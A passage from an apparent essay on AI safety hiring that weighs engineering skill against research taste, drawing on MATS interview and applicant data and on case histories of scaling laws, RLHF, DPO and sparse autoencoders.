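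MATS replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more hires, and so is worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the manager gets credit for half of the team's output. That calculation only divides credit. A manager with nobody to manage adds no research, so the organisation has to pay for the whole team. If everyone earns the same, one manager and five Iterators cost six salaries and supply five people's research. If an existing manager has time for one more person, one salary buys one person's research, which is better value. Whether to hire an Iterator or a manager next therefore depends on how much supervision is available, which a list of wanted staff doesn't show.

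### What had changed by the end of 2025

For the second study, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

By then, a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck at technical organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations could not grow with money alone. Employers looked for people who could work independently from the start, and they trusted credentials, interviews and publications less than a recommendation from a colleague they knew. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not get approval for new posts.

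Employers still wanted Iterators most. But Teichman considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. He defined it as the ability to find promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. By this definition, the shortages of taste and supervisors are largely the same problem, because much of what supervisors provide is taste, and junior researchers who already have it need less supervision.

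Employers still listed engineering among the skills they were missing. They wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, learn the existing infrastructure quickly and judge how much care to put into code based on how long it has to last. The frontier companies treated safety research and production implementation as separate jobs, much as Shah described. They filled implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already knew the company's systems. A company can therefore need these engineers badly without looking for many outside candidates.

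Some teams at frontier companies reported that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and teams were moving to agents that build entire features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did. They noticed when generated code was poorly designed and told the agent how to fix it, whereas juniors often accepted the code until it became so convoluted that somebody had to rewrite it. As writing code takes less work, recognising bad code becomes a bigger part of the job. Organisations expected to want fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years.

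This supports a version of Andy Jones's claim, because he too wanted engineers who could design and maintain large systems. But these employers valued judgement about software, which is closer to research taste than to the ability to write a lot of code. The interviews are also a year old, and newer models may make fewer of the design mistakes that senior engineers were catching.

Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. This forecast is hard to evaluate. Interviewees in 2024 had made conflicting predictions about future needs, and when a reader asked how well the first study had held up, MATS had not formally checked. Its impression was that the large companies still wanted Iterators but were looking for a cross between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least Iterators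 with exceptional taste.

### Two thousand fellows and their supervisors

The supply of junior researchers has grown quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to its comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, with about 100 mentors in a typical cohort.

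So many people apply that the field is unlikely to be short of people who want to run experiments. Applicant numbers are weaker evidence about the supply of great engineers, because a senior engineer with a well-paid job may not want to spend ten weeks as a fellow.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said on Haimes's podcast, *Into AI Safety*, that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in the field. Yet MATS was accepting only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme. Kidd said that at least 100 of the rejected applicants met its standard, and that he had passed their names to other programmes. So a fair number of people seem willing and able to supervise a ten-week project. The shortage of supervisors is probably worse among employers, who have to supervise new researchers for much longer.

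The shortage of supervisors makes vacancies for engineers harder to interpret. A team may attract many good programmers and still leave a post open because nobody has time to supervise a new hire. To an outsider, that vacancy looks the same as one that no good programmer applied for.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports that organisations struggle to find people who can lead work independently. It describes the typical engineer as someone who can turn vague requirements into a working system, and the typical research lead as someone who asks questions that open up new directions. But these sources are not all independent. The 2026 review acknowledges that it draws mainly on MATS and Kidd for everything except grantmaking, and BlueDot runs the introductory course it recommends to applicants.

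### The case that generalists are scarcer

Generalists run operations, manage programmes, recruit staff and start organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* presents evidence that the field trains far too few of them. Many generalist openings reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers, so leaving that post empty could reduce research output more than leaving a research post empty.

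80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) supports this view. The 38 people surveyed, who run organisations in the field, mainly had trouble hiring potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Engineers and researchers were not among the main answers, though the survey also covered non-technical organisations.

Kidd's experience suggests that the shortage is narrower than this. MATS recently hired only 2% to 3% of applicants for its operations roles, and he saw no lack of qualified candidates. He distinguishes operations staff from Amplifiers, whom he compares to technical programme managers in the software industry. Amplifiers need enough technical experience to work closely with researchers, and he thinks the field has no clear way of training them. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn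 2026 fellowship. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* suspects that organisations cannot define what they need and therefore write the wrong job requirements, in which case better adverts would remove part of the shortage.

Generalists may also be cheaper. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026), which compiles US visa filings, gives median 2025 salaries at Anthropic of $125,000 for research operations staff and $315,000 for "members of technical staff". Because the binding constraint depends on the gain per dollar, an operations hire would need to add only about 40% as much research as a technical hire to be equally good value. The interviews and surveys don't show whether operations hires add that much.

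### Counting vacancies

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses the adverts for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each advert has one or more labels for the main skills it requires. Subtracting the adverts labelled with both research and software engineering from the published total for each skill shows how many adverts asked for one skill without the other.

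| Employer | Adverts | Research only | Software engineering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 33% | 12% | 21% |

("Only" here means without the other of these two skills. The job may still require others, such as policy or management.)

Overall, demand looks much higher for research than for engineering, partly because the research figure includes policy research. At the large AI companies, demand for the two is about equal. But about half of these companies' adverts for software engineers (129 of 253) also listed information security, the most common skill in their adverts, so much of this engineering demand probably has little to do with alignment experiments.

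Adverts are also a poor measure of the number of jobs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, but they warn that a single advert may lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers also fill many posts without advertising them on a public board. How long each post takes to fill would be a better sign of scarcity, but the job-board analysis does not include it.

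### What employers pay

If employers found either engineers or scientists much scarcer, they might pay that group more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has one pay scale for both. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), an advert for its Model Transparency team, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000, with most of these hires expected to start at £85,000 to £95,000. Only scientists are required to have research taste, and only engineers are required to have experience building systems for machine-learning research. Both must be able to direct AI agents and check their work.

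In March 2026, Anthropic likewise advertised a single salary range, $350,000 to $500,000, for its combined alignment role. A salary in that range would pay for ten to fourteen training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, compared with about nine at the lower salary in another version of the advert. Computing power therefore looks like slightly better value at the higher salary, unless that salary attracts a better researcher.

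Equal pay scales don't show that the two skills are equally scarce. A government scale leaves little room to pay more for whichever skill is harder to find, and a wide pay range can hide large differences between individuals. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) reports base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists. Anthropic's visa filings have no separate title for scientists, so they can't be used to compare scientists' pay with engineers' either.

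### Whether employers can recognise research taste

Vacancies and pay reflect the value of research taste only if employers can tell who has it. When screening applicants for empirical research, MATS weights research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. General software engineering makes up 30% of technical execution, or about a tenth of the total score. Andy Jones, by contrast, treated software engineering as nearly the only firm requirement.

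Coding test scores only weakly predicted mentors' choices in the summer 2026 intake. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* shows that an applicant ranked by a mentor outscored an unranked one on the test about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an earlier cohort, coding scores predicted who got in but not how well they then performed.

MATS also tried a test of research taste, which 393 of the applicants took. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the screening score did, although the two scores were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean an identical order). Mentors therefore seem to value something that the screening score misses. The two scores may be more closely related among all applicants, because MATS had already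 removed most of those with low screening scores, which tends to weaken a correlation. Mentors' rankings are also only predictions of who will do good research.

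## Scaling laws and RLHF: how much depended on engineering

Hiring data can tell us whom employers want, but not what a finished piece of research needed. The histories of scaling laws and RLHF are documented well enough to help answer that second question. Scaling laws are not an alignment result, but researchers found them through the same kind of experiment, and several people at OpenAI, including Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, worked on both scaling laws and RLHF.

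### The first scaling laws for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's error falls predictably as the model grows. They measured error by the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For models with plenty of data and training time, they found

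L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and N₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling lowers it by about 5%, however large the model already is. The loss followed similar formulas for the amount of data and for computing power.

To find these trends, the team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' depth and width, and found that shape mattered very little compared with size.

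Kaplan and colleagues' most influential result was about how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on, so with fixed computing power, a larger model has to be trained on less text. They estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computing power. With ten times the computing power, a team should make its model 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times as large, and use only 1.9 times as much text.

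"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" lists what each of its ten authors contributed. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford built a fast implementation of the Transformer, the standard design for language models. Radford also developed the text datasets with Jeff Wu and Benjamin Chess. Tom Henighan contributed experiments on an older type of network, and Amodei gave guidance. In total, six of the ten contributed code or data.

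That work was necessary because a power law shows up clearly only across a wide range of model sizes, and someone has to train all those models comparably. The idea was partly old. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, traces the study of power laws in model size to at least the 1980s and credits two earlier teams with showing how error depends on data and model size in modern networks. Kaplan and colleagues added computing power as a variable, which let them study how to divide a computing budget.

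### A different answer two years later

OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" influenced the size of GPT-3 and of several later models from other companies. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same amount of text, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly less.

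Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were much too large for the amount of text. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division of a budget in three ways. In the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of computing power. In the second, they fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the bottom of each U-shaped curve. In the third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

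L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. For a fixed compute budget C, loss is lowest when model size is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)).

The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For ten times the computing power, an exponent of 0.5 means a model 3.2 times as large. The two rules move further apart as budgets grow:

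| Increase in computing power | Exponent 0.73: model size | Exponent 0.73: data | Exponent 0.5: model size | Exponent 0.5: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. It also needed much less computing power to run.

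*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis by the research group Epoch AI, corrected the third fit, raising its exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. With the corrected constants, the formula implies that a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's computing power to match Chinchilla's loss. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but faster training code would rarely save as much.

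### Where the difference came from

Neither team's code had obviously failed, so for two years nobody was sure why their answers differed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how much a model's parameters change at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the 2020 experiments had lowered it on the same schedule for every run, however short.

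Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 result with models of up to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs in all.

| Change to the set-up | Exponent on two datasets |
|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.86 and 0.84 |
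| Count the cost of the last layer | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.52 and 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation done by a language model's last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. In the models that Porian and colleagues trained, leaving it out understated the total computation by about 10% for larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

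Warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. The 2020 experiments warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Small models on small budgets should ideally have finished training by then, so completing the warm-up meant training them on too much text. As a result, larger budgets seemed to require only a little more text, and almost all the extra computing power seemed best used for larger models.

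The 2020 experiments also used a single batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments), so the best small models got only a few hundred adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered the exponent from a raw 0.88 to the 0.73 they recommended.

Learning-rate decay mattered little. Matching it to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final experiment reached about 0.5 without any decay. So the team that found the better rule had probably misidentified the cause of the error. Porian and colleagues also took measurements partway through runs and still got an exponent of about 0.5, yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to measurements taken early in training.

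Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They focused on embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary, which the 2020 team had left out when counting model size. By their formula, embeddings make up about 83% of a model that has a million other parameters, but less than 5% of one that has a billion. Leaving them out therefore makes model size appear to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song took the 2022 formula, left out the embeddings and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with at most five million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

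Kaplan and colleagues had a sensible reason for leaving embeddings out, because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve. But the choice also distorted another pattern. Noticing this takes both experimental taste and an engineer's knowledge of how much computation each part of the network requires. This history supports Andy Jones's view that the two roles had merged.

More engineers would not necessarily have caught the mistake in 2020, since they could have produced more runs with the same 3,000-step warm-up. Explaining the mistake later did not take an enormous amount of computing power either. One set of runs by Porian and colleagues used about 1/3,800 of the computing power Chinchilla needed. But they already knew what answer to look for, and it had taken the larger experiments of 2022 to show that the first rule was wrong.

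Both original studies needed engineering to train hundreds of comparable models. Without the idea of dividing a fixed budget, researchers could still have learned from the same runs that larger models do better, but not how large to make them. The expensive mistake was in the design and interpretation of the experiments, which falls between the engineering and the idea.

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but many developers have since chosen to train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*). *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula that, on one collection of training runs, extrapolates to larger models with about a third of the error of the 2022 formula.

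### A scaling study by one person

Andy Jones's work on board games, published the same year as his appeal for engineers, needed far less computing power. He asked whether experiments on a small problem could predict performance on a larger version of it. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board.

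The models learned by playing against themselves using AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Performance followed the same pattern on every board. The computing power needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, and results from small boards predicted results on larger ones.

Training took about 500 processor-hours on consumer graphics cards, and evaluation took another 100. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 processor-hours for each of their models, though on different hardware. Jones needed so little computing time partly because he chose Hex. Its difficulty is easy to adjust, and it has none of the minor rules that make chess or Go software complicated and prone to bugs. Small boards also need only small networks.

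Using such small networks created an engineering problem, because the slowest part of training was then running the game and searching through moves, which other AlphaZero programs do on a computer's main processor. Jones wrote both to run on the graphics card, so about 32,000 games could run at once. A single card could then train a network to play almost perfectly on the largest board in about three hours.

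Without this code, the study would probably have cost more than one independent researcher could afford, but Jones only had a reason to write it because he had the idea of varying the size of the problem. Since he supplied both the code and the idea, we can't tell from his case which was scarcer. His case does show that a good choice of problem can greatly reduce the engineering needed to answer a question.

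The study also benefited from other people's judgement. Kaplan suggested a small extra experiment on how computing power used in training trades off against computing power used during play. Jones found that ten times more in training could replace about fifteen times more during play. The result surprised Jones, and the experiment would have been easy to leave out. The same kind of trade-off became important for language models once developers began letting them reason at length before answering.

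He hoped others would check whether his findings held in different games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports complete or partial power laws in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers, using open-source models and training code. This supports the general link between playing strength and scale, but it does not test his predictions of large-board results from small-board ones.

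### How RLHF works

RLHF has more components than a scaling study. It lets people train a model on goals they can recognise but can't easily write down, such as giving a helpful answer. For language models, developers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. They then have it write several answers to the same prompt and ask people which is best.

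People can only compare a limited number of answers, so the developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

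Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step is risky because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those that people have compared. The language model can drift towards strange answers that score well for no good reason, so developers subtract a penalty for drift:

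R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, ρ is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 points. Without this penalty, a model that OpenAI researchers trained to write positive text produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

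### From simulated robots to text

The modern version of RLHF dates from 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al.) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. With 700 comparisons, the robots learned nearly as well as when they received the true score for each task. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

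Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, which had used it on much simpler tasks with hand-designed features. They described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks.

The earlier researchers lacked suitable algorithms, not just engineers who could build the idea. The 2017 team used two reinforcement learning algorithms that had only appeared in 2015 and 2016, so it implemented the idea soon after they became available. Money was not the obstacle, since a typical Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

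The system did need careful construction. The robot or game-player, the human comparisons and the reward model all had to keep updating one another. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned just part of the goal. In Pong, for instance, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Some of the most useful choices had little to do with software, such as asking for comparisons instead of scores and showing short clips instead of single frames.

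### The reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of the language model GPT-2. Daniel Ziegler, one of the two lead authors, was the software engineer Catherine Olsson had used as her example of quick retraining. For writing in a positive or descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the new model to the original more than 85% of the time.

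While reorganising the code, the team accidentally introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in one run, so the model learned to write what people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, which kept the text fluent. Because raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run.

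The episode shows that a coding mistake can completely defeat a sound design, though the failure was easy to recognise once somebody looked. The team's trouble with summaries was harder to detect.

For summaries, the researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and people strongly preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the paid labelers who compared summaries could check for copying quickly. The labelers agreed with the researchers on the best of four summaries less than half the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

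Part of the problem came from an ambitious system that Ziegler and colleagues had built to collect comparisons continuously while the model trained. They reported that its complexity slowed software development, that a bug in any part broke the whole process, and that they often discovered bad labels too late. They concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and planned to collect comparisons in batches instead.

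### Better labels, then InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made that change. They sent out large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They also gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

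People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. The team had about 65,000 comparisons, hardly more than the 60,000 used in 2019, so a larger dataset doesn't explain the improvement. The labelling probably made a big difference, but the team also used larger models and changed the algorithm, and did not measure the effect of each change separately.

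Engineering still mattered. Reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 processor-days. The core team had seven members, and the acknowledgements list four people for the pretrained models, six others and "many others" for computing infrastructure, and Scott Gray for fast low-level code. Much of the engineering therefore came from people outside the project who were also supporting OpenAI's other work. A small organisation would have had to find that help elsewhere.

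In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

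Ouyang and colleagues used the same steps as before and called their work a direct application of RLHF. Their main addition was the choice of data and the work of collecting it. Their baseline was GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' example answers. On customers' prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to that baseline 73% of the time, but they preferred GPT-3 models trained on two large public collections of tasks to the same baseline less than 30% of the time. The public collections did not represent what customers wanted. The paper lists nine of its 20 authors as primary, but it doesn't separate those who wrote code from those who designed the experiments.

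Outside OpenAI, reproducing this work took considerable skill. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the summarisation pipeline and listed more than 20 implementation details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). The original papers contain many such details. For example, the 2019 team trained the reward model and language model as separate networks because sharing parameters had failed. The 2020 team also kept the network that estimates future reward separate from the language model, to avoid damaging the language model early in training.

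The reinforcement learning step would have failed without this engineering, as the reversed reward shows. The method also required the idea of learning a reward from comparisons, which was already available by 2017. After 2019, the most important advance was probably in deciding what to ask people and how to supervise them. Better judgement also saved engineering effort, because collecting comparisons in batches made the software simpler.

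### A shortcut through the mathematics

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues removed most of the RLHF pipeline with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

It starts from a fact about the drift penalty. For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the model that achieves the best balance between reward and drift:

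π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real language model because there are too many possible answers, so the formula is impractical for finding the best model directly.

Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

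The reward model only ever uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x,A) − r(x,B) = β log(π(A|x)/ρ(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/ρ(B|x))

Everything on the right is easy to compute. By putting it into the formula for people's choices, developers can use the language model's own probabilities to calculate the chance that someone prefers A to B. They can then adjust the language model to fit the recorded choices, just as they would have trained a reward model.

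Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The difference in reward is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14, which means a 53% chance that people prefer A. If people preferred A in the data, training pushes the two probabilities further apart.

The 2020 summarisation system used four networks during reinforcement learning: the model being trained, a fixed copy of the original, the reward model and a network to estimate future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. DPO therefore avoids many of the details that can make an RLHF system fail.

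Ziegler and colleagues had published the formula for the best model in 2019 and used it to check how close reinforcement learning came to the best possible result. Many capable people must have read it over the next four years, while teams continued to build and debug the longer pipeline. This is good evidence that one idea can be worth a great deal of engineering, especially to a group without reinforcement learning specialists.

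The shortcut is weaker evidence that research groups should have hired for ideas instead, because nobody could have known in 2019 that it existed or whom to hire to find it. The earlier engineering had also shown that learning from comparisons was worth simplifying. And the shortcut depends on the drift penalty, which language-model researchers had adopted partly to keep reinforcement learning from going wrong.

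Developers using DPO still need a capable model and reliable comparisons, so it would not have fixed the labelling problem of 2019. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which worked less well in the 2019 experiments. About two-thirds of the time, people preferred summaries of Reddit posts from the model trained with continuous feedback to those from the model trained on a fixed set. A team that collects new comparisons as its model improves has to rebuild part of the RLHF pipeline that DPO removes.

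Later methods simplified the data or the assumptions further. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes identity policy optimisation, which does not assume a reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only a judgement that an answer is good or bad, not a comparison between answers. Large AI companies still use reinforcement learning heavily, partly because it can train models on tasks where a program can check the answer. For them, DPO reduced the engineering needed for one kind of training, but they still need people who can build the systems for other kinds.

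## Sparse autoencoders: large-scale engineering and a disputed research bet

Sparse autoencoders are a method in interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies what happens inside a model. Like scaling laws and RLHF, they took a great deal of engineering. Those two proved useful, but researchers still disagree about how much they gained from sparse autoencoders. If the skeptics are right, some very capable engineers spent years on a problem that mattered less than it seemed to, which would suggest that research taste was scarcer than engineering skill.

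### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called activations. Early researchers found that these were hard to interpret one neuron at a time, the simplest approach, because many neurons responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

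The leading explanation was superposition. On this theory, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. Letting the directions overlap slightly makes room for more of them than there are neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a separate network with two layers. The first, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths:

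fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the active ones:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

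The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets its size. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the network from lowering the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

Suppose x has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the model's activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could set the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, or it could set the third to 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both options reconstruct the activations exactly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 for the first option and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. If the third direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher sees one meaningful feature instead of two ambiguous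 numbers.

The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strong a feature is. Lowering the third feature from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. More importantly, the loss doesn't require a feature to make sense to people or to play any part in the model's reasoning, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

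In October 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a toy language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted thousands of features, many of which each responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Chris Olah, who led the team, later recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that around then he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. The team seemed to have a solution, but nobody knew whether it would work on a model that people used.

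Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) answered that question eight months later in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, using Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Andy Jones was one of the 26 authors, as was Tom Henighan, who had worked on the first scaling laws at OpenAI. The team studied activations from only one place, halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there and partly because the activations there are smaller and so take less compute to work with.

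The compute needed to train an autoencoder rises with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The team ran many small experiments to find the best way to divide a given amount of compute between the two, as Kaplan and colleagues had done for language models. The loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to plan the largest run.

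| Features trained | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The autoencoders used fewer than 300 features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, security flaws in code, and deception. When the researchers increased a feature's strength, the model's behaviour changed to match. They warned that a deception feature did not show that the model was deceiving anyone, since a model also needs to represent lies to discuss them.

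The collection was far from complete. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The researchers also had no accepted way to measure the quality of an autoencoder, so they used its training loss as a stand-in. A lower loss tended to go with more interpretable features, but they had little confidence that loss was the best thing to optimise.

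### What the engineers had to build

Anthropic described some of the work behind this result in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. One problem was shuffling the training data. Neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar activations, so an autoencoder trained on them in order keeps learning from near-duplicates. Shuffling is trivial when all the data fits in one computer's memory, but Anthropic's data no longer did.

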